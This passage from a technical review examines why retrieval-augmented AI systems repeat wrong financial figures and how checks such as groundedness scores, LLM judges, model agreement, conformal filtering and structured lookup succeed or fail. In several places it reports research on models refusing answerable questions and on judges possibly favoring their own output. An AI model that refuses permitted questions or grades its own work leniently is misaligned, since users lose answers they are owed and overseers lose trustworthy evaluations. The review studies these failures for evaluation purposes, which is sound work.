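Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Running code gives a definite result or an error message, while a search returns text of uncertain quality. But running code gives little protection against a wrong operand.

A broader comparison, *URAG* (2026), tested seven retrieval methods on eight datasets. Higher accuracy often went with lower uncertainty, but this did not hold when the passages were irrelevant or noisy, especially if the model had little built-in knowledge of the subject, as is usually the case with company figures.

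### When models decline to answer

Retrieval makes models less likely to decline to answer. In one comparison in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since documents also helped the models answer more questions correctly. But when the documents lacked enough information, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

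Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. A filing with the wrong revenue figure, $4.62bn, would pass their test. This definition is practical because the right answer isn't available while a system is running, but a check for sufficiency alone would not lead a model to decline to answer.

Models can also refuse too often. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models given only irrelevant documents refused questions they could otherwise have answered. They seem to refuse based more on whether the passages look relevant than on whether an answer would be correct.

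Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, separated missing evidence from false evidence by asking three small models the same questions with different passages. In the misleading version, one passage supported a wrong answer and four others contained no answer. To create the wrong answers, Setiawan swapped names, moved years by 10 to 30 years, or changed whole numbers by 10% to 30%. One passage changed the year of Mount Etna's last eruption from 2017 to 1997.

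When told to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information, the models answered at most 1% of questions with missing evidence. With a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and dataset. About 63% of these answers repeated the passage's false answer, and only 3% were correct. Setiawan doesn't report a separate rate for numerical answers.

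| Approach | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about declining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to decline if information is missing | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Decline if the answer differs from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Decline if a passage contradicts memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

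Step-by-step reasoning helped little, probably because the models were still checking whether the passages contained an answer. The two checks against memory stopped most of the misleading answers but also made the models decline many questions that the passages answered correctly.

These checks compare the passages with the answer the model remembers. If the model remembers no answer, or reports less than 50% confidence in the one it remembers, both checks accept the answer from the passages. Without passages, the model Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions, and both checks lowered its rate of misleading answers only from 13.6% to 13.0%. Larger models would similarly lack a confident remembered answer for most company figures, so the checks would help them little there.

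## Why common quality checks pass the wrong number

Companies that run retrieval systems usually check the answers as well as the model's confidence. The common checks compare an answer with rules about its form, the retrieved text, or another model's assessment. None of them checks whether the source is correct, and most don't check whether the figure answers the question. Both wrong growth rates in the revenue example can therefore pass all of them.

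### Five checks and two wrong answers

Suppose the system answers the question about growth in 2024 in one of these ways, with a link to the pages it used:

- "Revenue grew 15.5%, from $4.00bn to $4.62bn." The $4.62bn is false.
- "Revenue grew 16.7%, from $3.60bn to $4.20bn." The $3.60bn is the 2022 figure.

| Check | What it compares | What it can catch | Why both answers can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
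| Fluency and format | The answer with rules of language and layout | A missing unit, garbled text, an impossible value | Both are clear and give a believable percentage |
| Groundedness | Each claim with the retrieved text | Invented or misquoted figures | The text contains every revenue figure used |
| Citations | Each claim with the page it cites | Dead links, pages about something else | The cited pages print the figures |
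| LLM judge without a reference answer | The answer with the question and the judge's own knowledge | Incomplete or irrelevant answers, bad arithmetic | The judge doesn't know the revenue, and the arithmetic is right |
| Agreement between models | One model's answer with another's | Errors that only one model makes | The models read the same passages |

A judge can catch the 16.7% answer if the retrieved table kept its "2022" heading, but a judge that only checks whether the numbers appear in the retrieved text will pass it.

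### Groundedness and truth

RAGAS, a standard toolkit for scoring retrieval systems, calls its groundedness score "faithfulness". *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) describes the calculation. A model lists all the claims in an answer and checks whether each one follows from the retrieved context. The score is

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The 15.5% answer contains three claims: revenue of $4.00bn in 2023, revenue of $4.62bn in 2024, and growth of 15.5%. If the retrieved page wrongly gives $4.62bn, all three claims follow from the page and the answer scores 3/3. If the model instead used the true figure from its training data and gave the correct answer, "5.0%, from $4.00bn to $4.20bn", it would score only 1/3.

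*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a retrieved table row listed a company's net cash from operating activities as 5,641 and 9,108, without the year for either number. The question asked for fiscal 2023, and the reference answer was $5,641 million. An LLM judge gave a faithfulness score of 0.20 to a model that replied "$5,641" and 1.00 to a model that gave $9,108 in a full sentence. Caillaut and colleagues think the judge marked down the first reply for being so short. Even a perfect judge could only have scored the two equally, because both numbers were in the source and the row didn't show which one was for 2023.

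Caillaut and colleagues used RAGAS to score six models on several sets of financial questions. The models' average scores were 0.67 to 0.81 for faithfulness, but only 0.33 to 0.47 for factual correctness. The gap is hard to interpret because the researchers distrust many of the reference answers used to measure correctness.

Tools also define faithfulness differently. DeepEval, another toolkit, flags claims that contradict the context rather than claims that lack support. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model with no retrieved context scored 0.978 because it had nothing to contradict, while systems with documents scored 0.893 to 0.902.

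RAGAS can also be too strict. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used it to score 20 responses that the author had also labeled by hand. All 20 scored below 1, including five that the author had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS had counted advice, admissions of missing information, and arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported. Under that rule, the correct 5.0% would fail along with the 15.5%, because neither figure appears in the filing.

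Groundedness checks still help catch invented figures, such as the unsupported currency amounts that Li and Liu found in models' summaries. They can also catch a misquotation if the source is right and the checking model detects the difference.

### Correct citations to outdated documents

A citation can lead to a real page that supports the claim but is no longer valid. For instance, a company may restate last year's revenue in a later filing while the original stays in the archive. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice outdated documents, using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced.

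Each question asked which document specified a topic on a given date, and each wrong answer cited a document that was no longer in force on that date. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. In some conditions, they also saw a line from a record of which documents had replaced others. When the record was correct, they caught nearly every wrong citation, as a simple lookup would have done.

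Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force.

| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges could often work out the replacement themselves, but they mostly followed the record when it was wrong. After a warning that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors that the record had led it to miss. The warning also brought back false alarms about older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

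The test covered whole documents, not individual figures. A financial system with an incomplete list of restated reports could plausibly fail the same way, but Shah and colleagues didn't test one.

### Whether models notice an altered number

Groundedness and citation checks both rely on a model detecting that a claim and its source give different numbers. Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested this in *NumPert* with 260 true claims that fact-checkers had already examined. They altered the numbers in the claims, left the evidence unchanged, and asked models whether each altered claim was true. The expected answer was always "false".

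The first column below shows how often each model accepted the original true claims. The others show how often it rejected the altered ones.

| Model | True claims accepted | Raised by 10% | Random number | Minus sign added | Digits hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 82.7% | 83.6% | 96.7% | 54.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 73.2% | 90.6% | 47.1% | 19.2% |
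| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | 68.5% | 91.1% | 62.7% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 56.8% | 78.9% | 25.5% | 11.3% |

Most models caught most of the random replacements. GPT-5 missed a 10% increase, the size of the error in the false revenue figure, in about 14% of cases, and GPT-4o mini missed it in 43%. The researchers had also written the increased numbers out in words, which may explain some of the misses. In one case, a model compared a claim of $330,000 with evidence of $300,000 and dismissed the difference as minor.

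Models often treated an added minus sign as a typo, though only 51 claims were suitable for that test. When a claim's digits were missing, models tended to fill them in from the evidence. Whether that counts as an error is debatable, since a claim without its number is incomplete rather than false.

Showing the models examples of altered claims made them stricter. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 88.2% of the claims with an added minus sign, up from 58.8%, but it accepted only 63.1% of true claims, down from 71.5%. A company that used such a prompt would catch more wrong figures but also hold back more correct answers.

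The test used 2025 models, and newer ones may compare numbers better. But it paired correct evidence with wrong claims, and better comparison wouldn't catch an error in the source itself. If the filing wrongly says $4.62bn, a more careful checker will approve that figure more reliably.

### The system that the judge rated highest

A judge can also pass wrong numbers when it has the correct answer in front of it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters More Than Scale*, tested four ways of giving financial data to Llama 3.1 8B:

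- The baseline put the whole report excerpt in the prompt.
- The retrieval system supplied the 12 sentences or table facts most similar to the question.
- Structured memory stored each table figure with its row and column labels, then retrieved up to 12 of them.
- Free-form memory stored text along with earlier questions and answers, and added the most relevant pieces to the document.

A program extracted the number from each answer and compared it with the correct number, allowing a small tolerance. Llama 3.1 8B also served as the judge, deciding whether each answer matched the correct one. The table shows the results for 1,490 questions from *ConvFinQA* conversations.

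| System | Numerically right | Passed by the judge | Right on first question | Right on fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 52.75% | 57.52% | 66.75% | 30.56% |
| Baseline | 48.46% | 52.08% | 58.67% | 25.00% |
| Structured memory | 46.64% | 48.86% | 65.56% | 24.07% |
| Free-form memory | 43.22% | 63.76% | 53.21% | 20.37% |

Free-form memory had the lowest numerical accuracy and the highest score from the judge. The judge passed 314 of the system's answers that the program had marked wrong, compared with 138 for the baseline. Those 314 were about a third of all the free-form memory answers the judge passed. Liu and colleagues conclude that memory made the answers more fluent and plausible but tied them to the wrong measure or denominator.

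The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The judge only had to compare an answer with the correct one, so the result mainly shows that an 8-billion-parameter model is bad at this comparison. The judge was also the model that had written the answers, which may have made it more lenient.

The program could be wrong too. Liu and colleagues describe a scoring method that takes the last number in an answer, so it could mark a correct amount wrong if a year came after it. On *FinQA*, the judge passed 58.3% of the baseline's answers, but only 31.9% matched exactly. Liu and colleagues attribute most of that gap to formatting. They don't report a human check of the 314 answers, so some may have been right.

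Free-form memory may have had low accuracy because that system shared one memory across all the conversations, rather than because of the memory's format. Figures from one company's report could turn up in questions about another, while structured memory kept each conversation separate. Another table in the paper gives free-form memory an accuracy of 47.6%, just above structured memory, but the turn-by-turn results fit the lower figure.

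All four systems did worse as conversations went on. When the first answer was wrong, an average of 69% to 75% of the later ones were also wrong, depending on the system. The prompt included earlier answers, so an error could carry over. But later questions also depend more on context and may be harder. Conversations averaged only about three questions, so the fifth-question results cover a minority of conversations.

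On 492 separate questions from *FinQA*, the judge didn't favor free-form memory, which came last on both measures.

| System on *FinQA* | Exact match | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structured memory | 0.354 | 0.565 |
| Baseline | 0.319 | 0.583 |
| Retrieval | 0.256 | 0.537 |
| Free-form memory | 0.236 | 0.514 |

Retrieval scored below the baseline here, but the baseline already had the whole excerpt, so retrieval could only leave things out. The result doesn't show that a model does better without retrieved documents, because an archive too large for the prompt would allow no such baseline. Structured memory also selected a few facts and scored highest, so the result seems to depend on which facts reach the model and how clearly their labels identify them.

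### Stronger judges and reference answers

Other studies also found Llama 3.1 8B to be a poor judge. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) gave judges the correct answers to 330 questions along with a retrieval system's replies. On the stricter of its two measures of agreement with human graders, Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68.7%. On the looser measure, which distinguished less between correct and incomplete answers, both reached about 84%.

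An LLM judge with a reliable reference can be quite good at rejecting wrong answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used legal questions with official answers, and its LLM judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's replies. The judge passed only about 3% of the wrong replies, but it rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were vague.

Judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). Using a stronger model as the judge can help. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* changed its judge from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the rate of added claims found rose from 0.25 to 0.56 in Haiku's answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 in Llama's. The larger rise for Haiku's answers could mean that Haiku had favored its own writing, but the two models also write differently,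 which could explain the gap.

Giving a judge more information about the data can help as much as using a stronger judge. For example, a dictionary of field meanings let Yadav and colleagues' judge identify most mislabeled figures. A judge also does better when it is given raw figures early in a chain of agents than when it gets only the finished report.

Reference answers exist for test questions, but not for an analyst's question about 2024 revenue growth. Companies can still use them to measure how often their judge is wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating a financial judge against human-rated examples and treating its scores as diagnostic evidence rather than as the truth.

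### When several models agree

Some companies run several models and send only the disagreements to a person. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, explains why this misses some errors. For an amount such as revenue, each model's output is

output = true value + shared error + individual error

Agreement between models measures only how much their individual errors differ, because subtracting one output from another cancels both the true value and the shared error. If two models copy the false revenue figure, each output is 4.20 (the true value) + 0.42 (the shared error) + 0 (the individual error), so the difference between them is zero.

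Gun tested this with four open models and 15,600 annual reports from US companies. The models looked for numerical limits in debt covenants, which are conditions a borrower must meet, such as a cap on the ratio of debt to earnings. Keyword rules selected about 12% of the text in a typical document, and all four models read the same selection with the same prompt. The models agreed on about 89% of the reports.

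He then changed one rule without rerunning the models. Some reports have loan contracts attached, and the new rule counted covenants in those contracts as well as in the report itself. The share of reports with a covenant limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.30 points. The rule also altered a finding that a researcher might publish. The share of reports disclosing such limits rose by about 13 points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when the contracts were excluded, but by less than 8 when they were included.

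To see how often unanimous answers were wrong, Gun had newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI read 420 of the filings in full, including the attached contracts.

| Answers from the four models | Filings read in full | Filings with a covenant limit |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | 140 | 138 |
| Split | 60 | 48 |
| All no | 220 | 16 |

A unanimous "yes" was therefore very reliable. After adjusting for how he chose the sample, Gun estimates that 5.2% of the unanimous "no" answers were wrong, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 9.2%. About one in eight filings with a covenant limit got a "no" from all four models. Under a narrower definition that counts only limits the borrower must meet at regular test dates, about 1% of the unanimous "no" answers were wrong.

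All 16 misses came from rules that the models shared. In five, the keyword rules had left out the relevant passage. In eight, the prompt didn't cover that kind of clause, and in two, the limit was a formula that the program didn't count as a number. In the last, all four models had found the limit, but the program rejected their quotations because the sentence ran across a page break. A fifth model would not have fixed any of the misses. Adding models also doesn't help when they all receive the same top passages from a search that missed the right page.

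The full readings also came from language models, so they may contain shared errors. Gun labeled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' labels. Of the 30 with a settled answer, his labels matched on 24 and conflicted on two, and he was undecided on four. The study concerns whether a limit exists, so its error rates don't apply to wrong amounts.

Models can make the same errors even when they don't share a pipeline. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially the more accurate ones. Averaging scores from several judges doesn't remove an error they all make.

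### Filtering with a statistical guarantee

Conformal filtering is meant to offer a stronger guarantee than the other checks. It removes doubtful claims from an answer so that everything left is factual with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A model splits the answer into claims, and a scoring program rates how well the reference text supports each one. The filter keeps only claims that score above a threshold.

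The threshold comes from calibration questions whose claims already have labels. For each question, the method finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. With n questions and an allowed error rate of α, it sorts these thresholds and takes the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 50 questions and a 90% target, 51 × 0.9 is 45.9, so the filter uses the 46th lowest threshold. The guarantee holds only if new questions and answers resemble the calibration ones.

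Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested a filter that removes doubtful claims and is calibrated to guarantee that a target share of answers are fully factual. They used biographies based on Wikipedia, math problems and questions from a search engine. After calibrating the filter on ordinary answers, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully factual answers fell below the target, and fell further as more claims were replaced. On math problems, it dropped quickly even at 10% replacement. Calibrating on claims written by a different model could also break the guarantee.

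The researchers then also put false claims in the calibration set. When 25% of the claims in both sets were false, the filter met its target again, but it removed so many correct claims that far more answers were left empty. The standard measure doesn't reflect this loss, because it counts an empty answer as fully factual. When the researchers underestimated the share of false claims, factuality was still below the target.

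These results depend partly on gpt-5-nano, which labeled the claims. On a sample of 200, it agreed with two human labelers 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. Its labels were therefore about as consistent as human ones, but neither the model's labels nor the humans' are precise enough to check closely whether a 95% target was met.

Small models trained to decide whether one text follows from another can also catch unsupported claims. In the tests on biographies, they scored claims at least as well as much larger language models did, using less than a hundredth of the computing power.

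Chen and colleagues assumed that the reference text was relevant and accurate, and they labeled a claim factual if that text supported it. Under a 90% guarantee, a claim that revenue was $4.62bn therefore counts as factual if the filing gives that number, even if the number is wrong or the filing is irrelevant to the question.

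## What reduces the error, and what each remedy costs

Developers can guard against wrong figures before, while, or after the model writes its answer. Researchers have tested these remedies on different questions, with different models and grading rules, so the scores don't show which remedy is best. Most of the remedies make a system slower or lead it to withhold some correct answers.

### Looking figures up instead of searching for them

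Many wrong figures get into an answer because a number has lost its year, unit or company. US public companies also file their statements in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a data format that attaches these labels to each number. In simplified form, the example company's 2024 revenue would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Company | Example company |
| Concept | Revenue |
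| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2024 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 4,200,000,000 |

A program can require the first four fields for every lookup and return only a record that matches all of them. A request for 2023 revenue then can't return the $3.60bn from 2022, whereas training a search model on near misses only makes that mistake less likely. Researchers have tested three systems that use parts of this design, though none used XBRL to answer its test questions.

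Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, connected GPT-4o mini to the databases of LSEG, a financial data vendor. They used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside software. The inputs to most of their tools include a company, a period and a scale, such as millions. The system correctly answered 69.7% of the 990 questions in *FinDER*'s financial category. It reached 80.4% on questions that mixed several kinds of calculation and for which the tools had returned relevant data.

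They didn't test an ordinary document search with the same model, so the gain over ordinary search is unknown. The grades are also uncertain, because GPT-4o mini assigned them. It rated the data as relevant for 668 of the 990 questions and marked 73.8% of those answers correct. The overall score implies that it also marked correct about 61% of the answers to the other 322 questions, whose data it had rated less relevant. Either the ratings are unreliable or loosely related data was often good enough.

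The system did worse on *FinDER*'s other categories, where it got half the questions right. Many of those questions depend on text that isn't in the vendor's statement tables. A lookup also needs a period, which people often leave out when they have a single report in mind. The system must then guess the period or ask for it. But it may also ask when it doesn't need to, as happened with the prompt that made a model compare its data with the question.

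*CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) tested exact lookup on questions about Indian fixed deposits, which pay a set rate for a set term. A language model extracts the amount, the term and other details from the question. Python code then finds the rate in a table and does the calculation. Answers to calculation questions had to be within one rupee of the correct value.

| System | Calculation questions (101) | All questions (126) |
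|---|---|---|
| CIFQA, using Llama Scout 17B | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 70.3% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.3 | 45.1% | 53.6% |

The three commercial models had the formulas and rate tables in their prompts, and newer models would probably do better. When Parekh and colleagues turned off CIFQA's exact rate lookup, its accuracy on calculations fell to 76.7%. CIFQA scored 72% on questions about bank policy, compared with 100% for Claude. CIFQA also did worse than all three commercial models on questions about patterns in the rate table.

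A lookup depends on the details the model gives it. If the model misreads a deposit's term, for example, the code returns the rate for a different term. With Llama 8B reading the questions, CIFQA's accuracy on calculations was only 68.8%, although the lookup and calculation code hadn't changed.

*FinVeriQA* reports a more basic failure in a system designed to take exact figures from XBRL. During the test, the system's agents were still reading a sample file about the chipmaker AMD. When asked how NVIDIA's revenue had changed, the system presented the $7.10bn in the AMD file as NVIDIA's. Every number passed the built-in check, which compared the answer with the system's own notes but didn't check whether the notes were about the company in the question.

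### What agents still get wrong with tables

Agents that can query tables from company filings still choose the wrong ones. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 190 incorrect runs by the earliest cause of each error.

| Cause | Share of wrong runs |
|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported source | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 16.8% |
| Mismatched company, unit, measure or basis | 4.2% |
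| Wrong or unavailable period | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting error | 1.1% |

A language model assigned these causes and nobody checked them by hand, so the smaller categories are especially uncertain. The individual cases are clearer. One agent needed Walmart's income from continuing operations but used a table of its total pre-tax income. For the business outside the United States, it gave a fall of 8.9%, while the correct answer was a rise of 65.6%. Another compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. Both figures were labeled correctly, but the agent didn't check that the labels matched.

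Structured data can also repeat a company's own mistake. If the company mistakenly filed its 2024 revenue as $4.62bn, a lookup would return that figure with all the right labels.

### Strengthening the document's influence

Some methods change how the model chooses each token. Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

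The constant α sets how strong the adjustment is. Suppose a model remembers the example company's true revenue, but the document gives the false figure of $4.62bn. The scores below are invented, and they treat each figure as a single token.

| Figure | Score with document | Score without document | Adjusted score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.62bn, from the document | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| $4.20bn, from memory | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

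In a choice between these two figures, the model would give the true one a probability of 62% without the adjustment, but gives the false one 88% with it. The same adjustment would correct an error if the document were right and the model's memory were out of date.

AdaCAD, a later version, recalculates α for every token. It sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the document, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to about 0.69 when they don't overlap. The method treats a large divergence as a sign that the document contains information the model lacks, but a false document also produces a large divergence, because the measure doesn't depend on which source is right.

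*Don't Pick a Winner* tested AdaCAD on GRACE, a set of questions that come with correct, missing, false or conflicting facts from a knowledge graph. With false facts, AdaCAD's α averaged 0.345 on questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly from memory and 0.343 on those it answered wrongly. AdaCAD therefore gave the false facts about the same influence in both cases.

Given false facts on 267 questions that Llama could otherwise answer correctly, the ordinary model usually declined to answer, but it answered wrongly in 19.9% of cases. The share of wrong answers rose to 47.9% with CAD and 69.7% with AdaCAD, while the share of right answers stayed between 11% and 13%.

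The same study also ran these methods on 10,942 questions and documents from *ClashEval*, 89% of them with an altered document. Its score counts a declined question as zero:

score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / questions

Scores range from −100 (every answer wrong) to 100 (every answer correct). AdaCAD scored higher than the ordinary model with original documents (78.9 versus 75.3) but lower with altered documents (−67.0 versus −55.0).

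AdaCAD gained 3.6 points on original documents and lost 12.0 on altered ones. On these results, it gives a net gain only if more than 12.0/(12.0 + 3.6), or 77%, of the documents are right. Most archives of company filings would probably meet that threshold if false figures were the only problem. But a page about the wrong year also leads to a wrong answer, and in *T²-RAGBench* the best search put the right page among the top three only about half the time. When the right page is missing, AdaCAD might strengthen a mismatched figure.

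### Estimating how likely the document is to be right

*Don't Pick a Winner* describes an alternative that uses an estimate of how often documents are right. The system first prompts the model six times to list relevant facts from memory. A fact that appears in all six lists is more likely to be true than one that appears once. A small trained network estimates the probability that each fact is true.

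The model then receives the document together with these facts. It outputs the answer in the document, the answer from its own memory, whether the two conflict, and which one it selects as correct. Finally, a classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct.

The researchers trained the classifier on data in which one context in four was right. A user can supply a different share, π, and the system adjusts the odds of any answer that comes from the document:

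new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75]

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0, a model maximizes its expected score by giving its most probable answer when that answer's probability of being right is above one half, and declining otherwise. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is positive only when q is above one half.

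Suppose the classifier gives the document's $4.62bn a probability of 40% and the remembered $4.20bn a probability of 55%. If half the documents in the archive are right, the odds on the document's figure triple from 0.67 (0.40/0.60) to 2, which raises its probability to 67%.

| Share of documents that are right | Probability of $4.62bn | Probability of $4.20bn | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
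| 10% | 18% | 55% | $4.20bn |
| 25% | 40% | 55% | $4.20bn |
| 50% | 67% | 55% | $4.62bn |
| 90% | 95% | 55% | $4.62bn |

The probabilities in the third row add up to more than 100% because the formula leaves the probability of the remembered answer unchanged. In a real conflict, that probability should fall as the probability of the document's answer rises.

The example also shows why this method helps little with unfamiliar figures. If the model remembered nothing about the company, the system would decline in the first two rows and accept $4.62bn in the last two. It would probably treat a true figure the same way, so changing the setting would affect how often the system answers, but not how well it tells true figures from false ones.

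These are the results on *ClashEval*, where the estimate-based method used its default setting of 25%:

| Model | Method | Original documents | Altered documents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary prompt | 75.3 | −55.0 | −40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdaCAD | 78.9 | −67.0 | −50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Estimate-based | 44.8 | −38.6 | −29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GenRead, which ignores the document | −9.1 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
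| Qwen3.5 35B | Ordinary prompt | 84.6 | −71.7 | −53.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Estimate-based | 83.2 | −36.1 | −22.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Astute RAG, which starts from memory | 57.8 | −32.5 | −22.2 |

Nearly nine in ten documents were false, so the totals favor methods that rely less on the documents. GenRead had the best total for Llama largely because it declined to answer 62% of the questions. With Qwen, the estimate-based method gained 35.6 points on altered documents and lost only 1.4 on original ones, so it would improve the overall score if at least about 4% of documents were wrong. With Llama, it lost 30.5 points on original documents and would improve the overall score only if at least roughly two thirds were wrong.

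A formatting fault explains part of Llama's loss. When Llama answered "Piqray | 300 MG" to a question about a dose, the system kept the drug's name as a candidate and dropped the number. The researchers traced the fault after the test, and fixing it might recover some of the correct answers.

A company that considers a wrong figure worse than no answer could raise the threshold for answering. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 75%. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. For Llama's answers, the classifier's average probability was 49%, but only 18% of the answers were right. With altered documents, its probabilities didn't separate right answers from wrong ones for either model, and on drug doses no setting gave a low error rate.

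The method also did badly when the model knew little about the subject. On 1,000 questions about housing law, Qwen scored 2.0 with it and 11.4 with an ordinary prompt. The method needed about a dozen model calls per question, which raised the time per question from 0.07 to 5.2 seconds for Qwen and from 0.27 to 6.3 seconds for Llama. The token-probability correction from *ClashEval* is simpler, but in this test it scored −55.9 with Llama, worse than the ordinary prompt.

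### Recomputing the answer in code

Doing the calculations in code removes arithmetic mistakes and adds almost no time. In *FinVeriQA*, Mistral 7B got 29 of 100 financial calculations right, while Python got all of them right. A newer model, gpt-5, got 49 of 50, so the benefit is much smaller with a strong model. Only two of the 190 wrong runs that Guan and colleagues examined came from arithmetic, sign or accounting errors.

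Code doesn't check whether a calculation fits the question, so it will return either of the wrong growth rates in the revenue example without an error message. It also doesn't detect a wrong formula. To calculate Resource Industries' share of Caterpillar's segment revenue, one agent divided by the whole company's revenue and got 19.1%, although it had also retrieved the right denominator, which gives 17.5%.

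The model can also misstate a correct result. Another agent added −27 and 21 to get −6, then reported that Citibank's pension expense would increase by $6 million. Rerunning the calculation would not catch this error, because the sum is correct.

### Tracing every operand

A stricter check finds the source of each operand before it accepts the calculation. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a program that looks for a filed XBRL figure matching each operand's concept, period, unit and value. For a growth rate in 2024, it would need revenue figures for 2024 and 2023. It would reject the $3.60bn as the base, and it would reject a misprinted $4.62bn because the filed figure is $4.20bn.

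The program also needs an independent source for the formula. Companies file some formulas themselves, as lists of the items that make up a subtotal. Each item x has a weight w of +1 or −1:

subtotal = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Gross profit, for example, is revenue with a weight of +1 and cost of revenue with a weight of −1. For other measures, *VeriFin* uses a question template, a list of standard definitions or a definition in the filing. It gives no verdict unless it finds a complete formula and every operand.

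Guan and colleagues built on this approach with FinVerify, which adds checks on publication dates, definitions, and whether periods and units match. A language model extracts each operand with its labels and an exact quotation, and a program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence. The program then accepts the claim, rejects it or gives no verdict. The model can still attach the wrong label to a real quotation, and Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often that happened.

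In one set of agent answers, 46.8% were right before any check. Accuracy was 56.4% among the answers that an LLM judge accepted and 76.7% among those that FinVerify accepted. FinVerify reached a verdict on 81.2% of the claims.

On questions with matching XBRL data, FinVerify accepted only one wrong answer in 596 verdicts. Its overall accuracy of 97.0% implies that it also rejected about 17 correct answers. The near-perfect result is unsurprising if the benchmark took its reference answers from the same filed data. FinVerify's advantage over the judge was smaller when it had only a passage and a table from *FinQA* or *TAT-QA*, so access to filed data seems to account for much of that advantage.

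### Checking one claim at a time

A check on a long answer as a whole can miss one wrong number among its many claims. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits each answer into separate claims and sorts them into six types, such as numerical, temporal and computational. For a numerical claim, the system extracts the value, unit, period and entity and compares them with the retrieved table cells. For a computational claim, it picks one of 47 formula templates, retrieves the operands and recomputes the result, allowing a difference of 0.5%. It then rewrites any claim that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support.

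When GPT-4o and FinGround were given the same retrieved material from *FinQA*, 11.3% of GPT-4o's claims were contradicted or unsupported, compared with 3.6% of FinGround's, a reduction of 68%. Accuracy didn't improve, with GPT-4o answering 75.8% of the questions correctly and FinGround 75.1%. FinGround kept its claims much more consistent with the evidence, but that evidence could still be wrong or unrelated to the question.

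Guo and colleagues report several drawbacks. The system wrongly flagged 6.1% of claims, mostly because of words like "approximately" or because a company had restated a figure. It missed nearly three in ten wrong values that were within 5% of the truth. Answers took up to 3.8 seconds in 95% of cases. Rewriting claims introduced an error in 4.1% of them, so an answer with two rewritten claims would have about an 8% chance of a new error if the errors were independent. Removing the doubtful claims avoids these errors but lowered accuracy on *FinQA* to 70.2%.

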